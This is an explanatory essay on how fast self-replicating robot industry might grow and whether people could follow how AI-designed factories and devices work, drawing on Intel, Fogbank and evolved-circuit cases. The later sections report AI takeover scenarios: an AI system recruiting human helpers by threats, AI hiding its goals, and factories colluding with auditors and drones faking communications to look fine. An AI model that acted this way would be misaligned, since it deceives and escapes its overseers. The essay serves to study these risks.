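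Cotra said she was imagining millions of bodies, nearly all of them robots, with only thousands of people filling the gaps. Lee still disagreed, because of the mine in Chile and places like it. By then he was less sure of his own figure, which he said might be millions, or tens or hundreds of millions, and neither of them had a count to work from.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, the same range as Lee's first estimate for a society of directed workers. So on Lee's view, coaching by earpiece would let almost anyone do the work the machines now need specialists for, but would not greatly reduce the number of people needed. On Cotra's view, that number would fall by a factor of thousands. She considers the number crucial for judging the danger of an AI takeover, because an AI system that needed only a few thousand helpers might find enough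 of them through threats or recruitment. She would like someone to map the whole system behind AI, count the people it depends on and track how that number changes.

Cotra and Lee were asked what would change their minds over the next two or three years. Cotra named better robot hands, rising production of humanoids, and a growing share of the work in chip plants and power stations done by machines of any kind. She also said that stagnation in general-purpose robotics would lengthen her forecast for the robot route, though she gives some weight to another route through microscopic machines. The gains between Google DeepMind's models are evidence against such stagnation. Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still doing something that machines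 could not easily do. A successful trial at two Mercedes plants shows that a carmaker is interested, but to meet Lee's test a carmaker would have to buy humanoids by the thousand and keep them running without hiring a mechanic for every few.

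## How fast machines that build machines would multiply

Once robots do all the physical work of making more robots, the ones that people built make up a shrinking share of the total. How fast that share shrinks depends on the doubling time, which is the time a stock of machines takes to double in size. Suppose people build a million robots and then leave all further building to the robots. After one doubling there are two million robots, and people built half of them. After two doublings the human-built share is a quarter, and after *k* doublings it is 1/2^*k*. After ten doublings there are 1,024 million robots, and people built about 0.1 per cent of them.

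Published estimates of the early doubling time range from five weeks to a few years, so ten doublings could take anywhere from less than a year to more than two decades.

The formula assumes that people stop building robots. Even if they kept making a million a year while the total doubled annually, they would have built only 11 million of the 1,024 million robots after ten years, or about 1 per cent. But if they built a fixed fraction of the new robots at every doubling, such as one in ten, their share would settle at that fraction. The share measures only who did the physical work, not whether people could follow it.

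### The gain from directing people

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimated the doubling time in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they wrote for the research organisation Forethought and call a rough research note. They describe three stages: AI systems direct human workers, then robots replace the workers and make more robots without them, and eventually molecular machines take over because small things are faster to build.

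Davidson and Hadshar expect a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output during the stage when AI directs human labour. Coaching would make the average manual worker about twice as productive, and better planning would make the average firm about three times as productive, close to the best firms today. People who had lost office jobs to AI would double the manual workforce. Multiplying the three gives twelve, which they round to ten. In the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, they say this could happen within a few years.

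The factors for workers and firms may partly measure the same thing, since productive firms tend to employ productive workers. Workers also need equipment, and a steel mill cannot produce ten times as much steel through better coaching alone. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested a gain of five to ten times on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, but he called this a naive view that ignores the delay in building new tools for the workers.

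### Two routes to a year

For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar first estimate how long today's factories take to produce as much value as their physical capital is worth. By their figures, American manufacturers used $5.4 billion of physical capital in 2022 to produce $2.6 billion of value added, which is the value of their output minus the cost of the materials and services they bought. Dividing capital by value added gives about two years.

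Both figures should almost certainly be in trillions. Opportimes (2026), using Commerce Department data, puts manufacturing value added in 2022 at $2.65 trillion. FRED's *Real Value Added by Industry*, the official inflation-adjusted series, gives $2.281 trillion in 2017 dollars. Thomas's *U.S. Production* puts the 2025 figure at $2.9 trillion in current dollars. If the capital figure contains the same error, the ratio is still about two years.

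Davidson and Hadshar then shorten this to a year or less. They allow for the time it takes to build factories and the cost of robots, but they expect factories to run day and night. Most of the reduction comes from AI management, which they think could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They base that estimate loosely on the gap between average and top performers.

Simple division also treats every new factory as idle until the whole stock has doubled. If new factories started producing immediately, and all their output went into more factories, the stock would double in 1.4 years. Replacing 10 per cent of the capital each year because of wear would raise the doubling time to 1.8 years.

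The other route starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot could work day and night and be twice as productive as the average person, and so do six times as much work. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, enough to pay for the robot in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar do not think the number of robots could double in five months. The price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots has to double in one year, someone must build a whole factory for that year's robots, which raises this part of the cost tenfold. A five-month doubling would also require building factories in weeks, and they now take one or two years. These problems look manageable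 at a doubling time of one to two years. They then halve this doubling time, assuming that half the cost of a robot pays for human thinking that AI could do for almost nothing.

They trust the robot calculation less than the factory one. Both give about a year, but in their appendix they conclude more cautiously that the first doublings would take "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades". They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

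Shulman made a similar calculation in 2023 and got a shorter time. In his account, car makers convert their plants, which handle enough material to make a billion human-sized robots a year. He supposes that a $50,000 robot does work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and he expects fast growth to make capital ten times as expensive. But he thinks mass production, better designs and free AI labour could make robots ten times cheaper, which would cancel the increase. The robot population would then double in less than a year at first, and later in months.

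In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2024), Shulman extended the argument to chips and energy. A $30,000 AI chip that did the work of someone paid $100 an hour would pay for itself in 300 hours. Solar panels in the best locations generate as much energy as was used to make them in about eight months. He thought that if panels improved by another factor of ten, the energy supply might double in a month, even allowing for the new panel factories.

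Shulman's two factors of ten are round guesses, and his answer depends on them cancelling out. If the savings were only threefold, capital would still cost more than three times as much as it does now. Wages are also a poor guide to how fast machines can copy themselves. A robot's work is worth $240,000 a year only while labour is scarce, and a billion robots would end the scarcity. Shulman acknowledged this problem, telling his interviewer that the financial and physical returns would diverge and that he used money only as a first step towards estimating the physical copying time.

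### Counting the whole supply chain

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, works from what industries use instead of what workers earn. For his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he took the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He combined these with data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. If all output goes into growth, then

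x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here *x* lists every industry's yearly output. *Ax* is the part other industries use up as materials, *Dx* is the part that replaces worn-out equipment, and *gKx* is the part that adds new equipment. *K* is how much equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, and *g* is the growth rate. Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine described earlier, also worked out how to find the highest *g* that all industries can sustain together.

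Suppose there is a single industry, whose machines are worth $100 and produce $100 of goods a year. Of that, $40 goes on materials and $10 on replacing worn-out machines. The remaining $50 buys new machines, so the industry grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in about 1.4 years.

Binder finds that the American economy could double in 1.1 years if labour were free and plants kept their present hours, or in 0.8 years if they ran around the clock except for maintenance. In the round-the-clock case, paying for robots at $30,000 each and the computers to control them lengthens the doubling time to 0.9 years. Costlier mining and energy raise it further to 1.0 years, and construction and delivery delays to 1.2. If people consumed nearly half of the output, it would be 2.2 years. Binder's later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests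 half of its output.

The result does not depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 wealthy countries and got doubling times from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany. Those figures leave out Britain and Ireland, whose data he distrusts. He found no reliable figures for China.

Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because a half-built factory ties up machines that could have been making more machines. Binder assumes that materials for a building wait six months on average before the building becomes useful, which corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so a year is not especially optimistic. If the average wait were two years, that alone would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years.

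Wear makes less difference. Binder's calculation includes the value that American equipment and buildings lose each year, which is 10 to 20 per cent for equipment and 2 to 4 per cent for buildings. But these rates describe ordinary machinery that people maintain, and no one has comparable figures for humanoids. In Binder's pessimistic case, robots and computing cost ten times as much and the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years, which gives a rough idea of the effect of short-lived robots.

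The estimate is weaker on energy. The 1.2-year figure allows for energy by doubling the capital that mining and fuel extraction require. When Binder modelled an economy running on solar power with four hours of battery storage, the doubling time was 1.5 years even before he added construction delays. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. He expects the economy to quadruple before cheap oil largely runs out, and says that doing without fossil fuels would put the doubling time closer to two years than one.

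These figures also describe an economy already reorganized for growth. Machinery makes up 17 per cent of output in Binder's model, compared with about 1 per cent today. If growth starts from the present economy, he expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production could rise from near zero to tens of millions in that time, because manufacturers can convert existing plants. The human-built share would be hard to calculate in those years because people and robots would work in the same factories.

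Later growth could be faster than Binder's main estimate. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he considers removing equipment needed only for human workers, copying the most productive plants, and putting up cheap, short-lived buildings.

### A machine shop that fits in a shed

Carl Feynman gets a much shorter time by making the machine small. In *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), he describes an "Autofac", a metal shed about a metre across that weighs 50 kilograms and contains a small robot, a lathe, a mill and other tools. Someone feeds it 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and it builds a second Autofac in about a month.

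Feynman uses the price of machine tools to estimate that a machinist would need a year to build another machine shop, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. The Autofac's tools are a fifth of normal size, which he argues makes them five times faster. Working without rest gives another factor of four, but he doubles the time because the robot is clumsier than a person. A year divided by 20 and then doubled is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

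At that rate there would be a thousand Autofacs after a year and a billion after three. Feynman assumes that each one can make at least seven copies before it wears out. Such wear barely slows growth, because the copies are soon making copies too. With exactly seven copies per machine, the number of Autofacs would grow by a factor of 1.99 every five weeks instead of 2. If each made only two copies, the factor would be 1.62 and the number would double about every seven weeks, and if each made only one, the number would never grow.

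The five-week figure leaves out most of the supply chain. Each Autofac draws 3 kilowatts continuously, so a billion would need 3 terawatts. Feynman wants groups of them to build large windmills, but he has not worked out the tools or materials required. He also estimates that one steel mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs. A billion would need about 67,000 mills, and the calculation does not include the time to build them.

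### Learning curves and fruit flies

Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double faster as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, costs fall by a steady proportion each time production doubles. Across the whole economy, it takes about three doublings of production to halve the cost. They guess it would take between one and five for robots. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same resources produce twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

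Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. Ten doublings would then take about 5.4 years instead of ten. At the ends of Davidson and Hadshar's range for how quickly the doubling time halves, ten doublings would take two years or seven and a half. The calculation assumes that everything else a robot economy needs gets cheaper at the same pace. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower improvement in power plants, for example, could hold back the rest.

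They also extend the curve to the point where the Earth runs short of energy. A robot as efficient as a human body would need 100 watts, so 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times as many humanoids as manufacturers had made by 2025. By then the number of robots would be doubling every few days on their cautious assumptions, every few hours on their middle ones and in less than a second on their most aggressive ones. Nobody could build a humanoid in under a second, so at least the most aggressive projection must fail well before the robots reach that number.

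Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate an upper limit on how fast machines could multiply. Fruit flies have bodies and simple brains, and their populations can double in days, so the pair think machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Shulman adds that duckweed can double in a couple of days, and some cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, in 12 hours.

These organisms prove that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly, but not that machines made of steel and silicon could do it. The comparison also depends on what the organism gets from outside. Shulman points out that the fastest bacteria have abundant food and ideal conditions, and that a system would be slower if it had to build its own energy supply. A fruit fly in a jar of mashed banana has what factory designers would call low closure, because its food is supplied from outside.

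### Rules and unfinished automation

The estimates treat physical obstacles very differently.

| Estimate | Early doubling time | Construction time | Energy | Wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | About a year, perhaps a few | Rough allowance | Only as a final limit | Left out |
| Shulman | Under a year, then months | Tenfold rise in capital costs | Solar panels' payback time | No separate allowance |
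| Binder | 1.2 years, or 2.2 with consumption | Included | Included, but not for a fully electric economy | Included, at rates for ordinary machinery |
| Feynman | Five weeks | Left out for windmills and steel mills | Comes from outside at first | At least seven copies per machine |

None of them models a government that refuses permission. Forethought describes Binder's result as annual doubling even under heavy regulation. His tables do reflect the rules American industry followed in 2017, but companies then were not applying to double the electricity grid every year or two. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but doubts it could stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours.

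*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on a forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. That seems right, since Binder calculates what would happen if full automation arrived, not whether it will. A broader review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), found explosive growth plausible if AI could replace most human labour, but concluded that high confidence was unwarranted. Its open questions included regulation and physical bottlenecks.

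The economists Jones and Tonetti expect much slower change. In their model, output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. The tasks that people still do improve slowly and hold back the rest of the economy, even after machines have taken over most of the work. Their paper is preliminary, and they call their use of ChatGPT to estimate the pace of automation its weakest link.

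Binder replies to this kind of objection that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it. Production could then grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. The original, human-built robots would by then make up about 5 per cent of the total, though every later robot would still include some human work. Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by that point. Lee, who thinks the last 1 per cent of a job can stay with people for a long time, would not expect this.

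### Imported parts

Parts can limit growth in the same way tasks can. A system that weighs 100 tonnes, about as much as NASA's lunar seed, and has 96 per cent closure needs 4 tonnes of imported parts for each copy. Ten doublings turn one system into 1,024, and the 1,023 copies need about 4,100 tonnes of imported parts in total. About half of that goes into the last doubling, so the supplier has to keep doubling its deliveries too.

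Suppose the system could double every year, but its supplier can deliver only 400 tonnes a year, enough for 100 copies. The first seven doublings bring the stock to 128 machines. After that, the stock grows by only 100 a year, however many machines are ready to build more, so it takes 16 years instead of ten to reach 1,024. Raising closure to 99 per cent would cut imports to 1 tonne per copy, but this would allow only two more doublings before the same supply ran short. Because of this limit, some people see imported parts as a possible safeguard.

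Each copy of Feynman's Autofac needs a "starter pack" of about a kilogram of electronics, copper wire, grinding wheels and other parts that the machine cannot make. A billion copies would need a million tonnes. The kilogram seems to leave out lubricant, which he puts at 6 per cent of the input by weight, or another 3.6 kilograms per copy. One reader told him that he was underestimating the difficulty of the starter pack and should compare effort, not weight. Steel is cheap because it is easy to work, so a machine that makes all its own steel parts may be doing only the easy part of the job.

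Binder's model treats the United States as a closed economy that makes everything it uses, which is an obvious problem for the advanced chips the country imports from Taiwan. A reader commented on his series that chip plants might be the main bottleneck because they are complex and slow to build. Binder answered that chips account for too little of the total capital to slow growth much, and that a larger chip industry could make up for the long construction times. But he had not studied the problem in detail, and acknowledged that his tables might miss a chip shortage because they group chips into a broader industry.

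## What it means to be unable to follow how something is built

After ten doublings, people would have built about 0.1 per cent of the robots, but they might still understand all of them. If every new factory were an exact copy of the first, engineers who could explain the first could explain the rest. People could also build a factory themselves by following an AI system's instructions, and might not understand it.

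Following the work means knowing what the builders are doing, why they do it that way, and what the product is for. Different people can know different parts of this. In the motor plant described earlier, a welder knows that she is joining a numbered frame to a numbered plate. The engineer who chose a thick plate knows that a thin one would shake. The directors know that the motors are for robot arms, though they may never have seen the plate. Together these people can follow the work, but they would lose part of that ability if one of them left without passing on what they knew.

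### Predicting, testing and proving

People can rely on a machine without following how anyone built it, for example by predicting its behaviour from its past. A clerk with a year of shipping records might accurately forecast next month's output of motors while knowing nothing about motors. The forecast could easily fail if something that had stayed the same all year changed, such as the supplier of copper wire.

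People can also check by results, judging a design or factory by what they see it produce, without understanding how or why it works. Suppose inspectors pick 1,000 motors at random, run them and find no failures. If 0.3 per cent of all the motors were faulty, the chance of 1,000 passes in a row would be 0.997^1000, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent are faulty. But if they ran the motors in a warm room, they have learned very little about how the motors would behave in a freezer.

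Engineers can also prove that a design meets a stated requirement, such as that two robot arms never enter the same space at once. A proof covers every case in the mathematical model, including cases nobody would think to test. It doesn't show that the design meets requirements nobody stated, and it holds for the real arms only if the model describes them well. Once software has checked the proof, a manager can rely on it without knowing why the arms never collide.

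Someone who follows the work can still make mistakes that a test or a proof would catch, but knowing the reasons for a design helps when conditions change. An engineer who chose a thick plate to stop vibration knows that she can repaint it but should be careful about cutting holes in it. A colleague who knows only that the plate passed its tests cannot tell which of these changes is safe.

### Whose ignorance, and for how long

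Someone who says a machine is not understood may mean that one person does not understand it, that nobody does yet, or that nobody ever could. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave definitions that help separate these meanings in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a particular time if the person does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowing its results. It is essentially opaque to them if, given the kind of being they are, they could never know all of those elements. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations. A large weather model, for example, performs more calculations in a second than a forecaster could check in a lifetime.

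The definition refers to a particular person or other agent, so the same factory could be opaque to its owners but not to the AI system that designed it. It also sets such a high standard that nearly every factory is opaque to each of the people who work there, since hardly anyone knows every relevant element of a large factory. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* points out that Humphreys's definitions leave room for degrees. For a factory, it is more useful to ask how much people don't understand, and which parts, than whether they understand everything.

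People may also lack the time to read a design, even if they could understand every page. Suppose the design of a factory fills ten million pages, and an engineer can study 100,000 pages a year. One engineer would need 100 years to read it, but a team of 1,000 could finish in about five weeks, ignoring the work of combining their findings. Now suppose the number of factories doubles every year and each new factory has its own, equally long design. The tenth doubling adds 512 factories, and the same team would need about 51 years to read their designs. If the new factories were identical to the first, the team would not need to read any more designs after the first five weeks.

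If a design is beyond human understanding, no number of engineers could understand it, however long they had. Nobody has a reliable way to recognise such a design in advance. A team that has failed for a month cannot easily tell whether it needs another month or will never succeed. So when experts say that people cannot understand something, they may only mean that nobody has understood it yet.

### What people already make without fully understanding it

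In 1958 Leonard Read, founder of the free-market think tank FEE, published *I, Pencil*, an essay narrated by a pencil. It claims that no single person knows how to make a pencil. Read traces the wood to loggers in the American West and the graphite to miners in what is now Sri Lanka, and then turns to the people who made the loggers' saws and grew their coffee. He wanted to show that a market can coordinate all this work without anyone in charge.

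A pencil is opaque to each of these people, but much less so to all of them together. The loggers can explain how they choose a tree, the chemists can explain the eraser, and everyone knows what a pencil is for. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* connects Humphreys's idea with the older subject of the division of labor, which Adam Smith and Charles Babbage had written about. A motor plant that people build to an AI system's unexplained design is different, because an investigator could interview everyone who worked on it and still not find out why the winding machines stand where they do.

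Chip makers have even made it a rule to work without knowing all the reasons their processes work. In Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), a recorded talk, Intel's former chairman Craig Barrett recalls that the company was weak in manufacturing in the 1980s, when Japanese competitors often undersold it on its own products. Intel studied how its competitors worked and over the following decade standardised production across its factories.

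When chip makers moved a production process to a new plant, engineers there usually changed some of the equipment and steps to improve the process or to suit the plant. As chips became more complex, these changes caused unforeseen problems that delayed production and worsened the results. Under the Copy Exactly rule, engineers reproduce the process as closely as they can, including details that have no known effect. Intel's *Manufacturing Capital*, a page for investors, describes new processes as "transferred identically" from a central development plant to each factory.

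Intel's engineers know what they are doing, what the chips are for, and the reasons for many of the steps. They copy the rest because they cannot be sure which details matter. The copier in von Neumann's self-replicating machine similarly duplicates the instructions without interpreting them. Copying keeps a process working as long as nothing in it has to change, but it doesn't help engineers when a supplier stops making one of the chemicals.

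The American nuclear weapons programme had a similar problem with Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in some of its warheads. Factories made it in the 1980s, and in 2000 officials decided to make it again to refurbish the W76 warhead for submarine missiles. According to a passage Fox News quotes from *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), GAO's review of the refurbishment for Congress, the agency in charge "had kept few records of the process", and almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left.

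TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* draws on an account that Los Alamos National Laboratory published in 2009. Engineers reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, but the new material had quality problems. They eventually traced these to the absence of an impurity that had been in one of the ingredients in the 1980s. Fogbank had depended on it without its makers knowing. Modern purification removed the impurity, so the engineers had to add it back.

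In its August 2009 answers to common questions, reposted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency said that it had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008 and that the new material was as good as the old. It also denied that Fogbank was then delaying deliveries to the Navy. Fox News, citing the auditors, reported that Fogbank was partly responsible for an earlier delay of more than a year.

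Keeping better records and a few experts would have prevented much of this trouble, but probably not the impurity problem. The original makers could have written down everything they knew and still left out the impurity. The tacit knowledge of chip plant technicians is different because at least somebody has it. The makers of Fogbank thought they could explain their process, and the material had passed its tests, so they had no reason to suspect a gap in their knowledge until an ingredient changed.

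### Designs that came from machines

In each of these cases people had at least chosen the process, even if they could not fully explain it. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex left the choice of design to an algorithm. He used a chip whose cells a computer can reconfigure, and gave the algorithm a corner of ten cells by ten. A string of 1,800 ones and zeros specified what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from. The circuit had to distinguish between tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second by outputting five volts for one and zero volts for the other.

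Telling the tones apart would be easy with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, and the tones repeat at least tens of thousands of times more slowly, which is why many people thought the task was impossible. The algorithm began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the tones. It kept the best string and produced the other 49 for the next generation by combining and mutating high-scoring ones. By about the 4,100th generation, the circuit appeared to work perfectly. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations and took two or three weeks.

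Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no chain of connections leading to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. The circuit worked across the range of about ten degrees Celsius that the chip had experienced during the experiment, but made errors when Thompson heated it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent.

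Researchers who later probed the circuit found that all activity in it stopped within 20 nanoseconds of the start of each input pulse. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the circuit produced the right output for a pulse of that length. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips behaved this way. The researchers guessed that a small electrical charge was slowly building up or draining away somewhere in the chip, but they could not confirm it.

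They did work out how the rest of the circuit turned this unknown effect into a steady output. They also found that every pulse reset the circuit to the same stable state, so it was very unlikely to start malfunctioning after months of normal operation. The half-second tests could not have shown this. A partial explanation was enough to settle one of the main worries about using the circuit, though its central mechanism remained unknown. The circuit also shows that even a small design can be hard to understand.

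Engineers now use related methods for commercially important hardware. Kaushik Sengupta's group, for example, uses AI to design chips for wireless communication (Princeton University, 2025). Engineers usually start with circuits they understand and adjust them towards the performance they need, which Sengupta thinks restricts designers to "the human imagination". His group starts with the desired performance, and an AI system works backwards to a layout that provides it. According to SciTechDaily, this cuts weeks of expert work to hours.

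The resulting shapes look random. Live Science reports that the team manufactured the chips and measured better performance than existing designs achieve. But the AI system can also produce faulty layouts, so people still have to check its work. The article quotes Sengupta as saying, "Humans cannot really understand them", but the team knows each chip's exact layout and purpose, and standard physics predicts how radio waves will behave in it. People lack only a short explanation of why this layout works better than one they would have drawn.

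Physicists had a similar reaction to some AI-designed instruments, but then found explanations. Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first designs were "really not comprehensible by people". The designs were for detectors of gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space caused by events such as collisions between black holes. The American observatory LIGO detects these waves by bouncing laser light along two four-kilometre arms and comparing the arms' lengths.

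*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a computer search for new detector designs. The search began with a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters that had up to 463 adjustable settings. Changing the settings could turn the grid into many different instruments, including Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO. The program adjusted them to make a simulated detector as sensitive as possible, with penalties for such things as too much laser power. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found more than 50 designs that beat a version of Voyager whose own settings the team had optimised. These comparisons were all simulated, and the best design was about five times as sensitive in the frequency range it was designed for.

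The team then removed every part that made little difference, first automatically and then by hand, and tried to explain what was left. Quanta Magazine reports that one design took months to understand. That design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the detector. The physicists concluded that the ring probably reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but no one had tried. Krenn and colleagues explain three designs in detail. They call the one for observing the aftermath of neutron-star mergers the least intuitive, and its simplified version is only half as sensitive as the original.

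Adhikari's first impression was therefore wrong, or at least premature, which is a reason for caution about Sengupta's remark too. A few months of work may not be enough to explain every design, however. The physicists explained three of more than 50, and they chose which ones to investigate. A team that needs months for each design could not keep up with a factory that changed its design every week.

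The search also produced designs that scored well without being good detectors. When the program tested each design at too few frequencies, it found designs with narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. Krenn and colleagues fixed this by testing at 100 frequencies. The main score also left out thermal noise, the disturbance caused by heat in the mirrors' coatings. The physicists calculated it later and found it unacceptably high in the simplified designs with very short spaces between mirrors, so they optimised these again with a minimum length of five metres instead of ten centimetres. They could recognise both problems because they knew what a detector was for and what their test had left out.

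Mario Krenn had an earlier surprise with software that designs quantum experiments. According to Quanta Magazine, it proposed a new way to entangle particles that had never interacted, and Krenn was sure the design was wrong. His team then analysed it mathematically and found it would work. In December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported building the experiment successfully. People understood this design before anyone built it, so they could easily have rejected it. Thompson's circuit was already running on a chip when he began to investigate it. Investigating a small circuit after it is built hardly matters, but a company that starts investigating a factory after it opens has already paid for it and may depend on what it makes.

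### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians can establish that a result is correct even if almost nobody understands the proof. Dan Kagan-Kans recounts in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In such a proof, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program checks each step. Anyone who trusts the program and understands the statement of the theorem can rely on the result without reading the proof.

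A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. It settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of mathematical questions, but the other half, known as the mass gap, was still open late that month. Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained in their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. The program had checked every step before the committee accepted the proof, and that check did not require anyone to be able to explain why the theorem is true.

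Many mathematicians do not think a computer's check of a proof is enough. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. They believe that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. One reason to agree is that mathematicians often use the ideas in a proof to solve other problems, which they cannot do unless they understand those ideas. The computer's check may be enough for an engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true.

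The owners of a factory might want the same arrangement, in which an AI system designs the plant and a computer verifies that the design is safe, but no one knows how to write a complete statement of what the verification must establish. A theorem has such a statement. Experts must check for themselves that it matches what they meant to ask, because the checking program cannot detect a mismatch. For a factory, it is easy to express formally that the plant makes 1,000 motors a day, but not that it does nothing its owners would object to, because they cannot list everything they would object to.

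Proofs about parts of the plant would still be useful. Engineers could prove that, in a model of the furnace, the controls always keep the temperature within a certain limit. They would then have to check whether the real furnace behaves like the model. Nobody could have proved from its wiring diagram alone that Thompson's circuit worked, because it relied on physical effects that the diagram leaves out. A factory also changes after the proof is finished, as parts wear out and operators give it new instructions.

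### What else the factory can do

In all these physical cases, from the pencil to the gravitational-wave detector, people knew what the product was for, and most of the products could do little else. A detector with an unexplained ring of mirrors may work badly, but it will not start producing weapons. Not knowing why such a design works puts the money and the experiment at risk, but it hardly affects who is in control.

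A factory that can make more factories differs from a detector because it has to be versatile. The constructor in von Neumann's machine builds anything whose description it receives, so what it has built so far shows little about what it could build next. Checking results therefore provides much weaker evidence about a general-purpose factory than about a detector. A plant that has produced good motors for three years might still be able to produce something dangerous.

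Suppose one plant winds motors in a pattern that no engineer can explain. Its machines can wind nothing else, and only motors leave the building. Workers at a second plant use familiar tools and can give a good reason for every step, but they do not know what the finished machines are for or what other instructions the tools would accept. By the three-part definition, people do not fully follow the work at either plant. The second plant threatens their control more, even though its workers could answer far more questions about their work, because they have no reason to refuse a job that looks ordinary and the plant's owners would not know what to watch for.

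People still sometimes need to know why a process works in order to control it. The makers of Fogbank could not fix their process until they found out why it had worked. If only an AI system could explain why a factory worked, people would need that system for every serious repair and might be reluctant to switch it off. Unexplained parts can also have hidden abilities. The cells with no route to the output on Thompson's circuit diagram looked useless, so an inspector would have ignored them. Factory equipment that looked just as useless might serve a purpose its designer had not mentioned.

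Learning what a factory is for is also less useful than learning what it can do. Its purpose depends on somebody's intentions, which can change at any time and may have been misrepresented from the start, as in the *AI 2027* ending where the AI system hides its goals. Its abilities depend on tools, materials and software, which outsiders have a better chance of examining. If it can make "almost anything", they would also need to ask how long a change would take, what the factory would need from outside, and who could order it. The motor plant's neighbours would have time to notice and object if it needed six months and a shipment of new tools before it could make military drones, but they might have no warning if it needed only a new file.

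## The case that machines will build factories people cannot follow

A company could make a series of decisions that each looked sensible and end up with a factory that its engineers could not explain and that could switch from motors to weapons overnight, though few companies would knowingly order one. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team, wrote a short story about how this might happen. He uses "alignment" to mean that an AI system is trying to do what people want.

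### From sensible plans to unreadable factories

The story begins with AI systems running factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and helping to design new factories and their robots. Other AI systems decide where to invest, using forecasts and audits that AI also produced. Investors cannot tell whether they are in a bubble, but they see huge solar farms going up and want a share. At this stage, everything still more or less makes sense to people.

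Then the designs become harder to judge. Engineers trained AI systems to produce factory designs that looked good to them, which works only while they can tell a good design from a bad one. Now they don't know exactly what the robots in a proposed plant would do, how the design trades quality against robustness and cost, or why one robot is better than another.

So people judge by results. They know that companies pay their shareholders, that customers like the products and that American cities survive in simulated wars. But some of these results turn out to be fake. One factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent earnings that aren't backed by real revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt its outgoing communications to make everything look fine.

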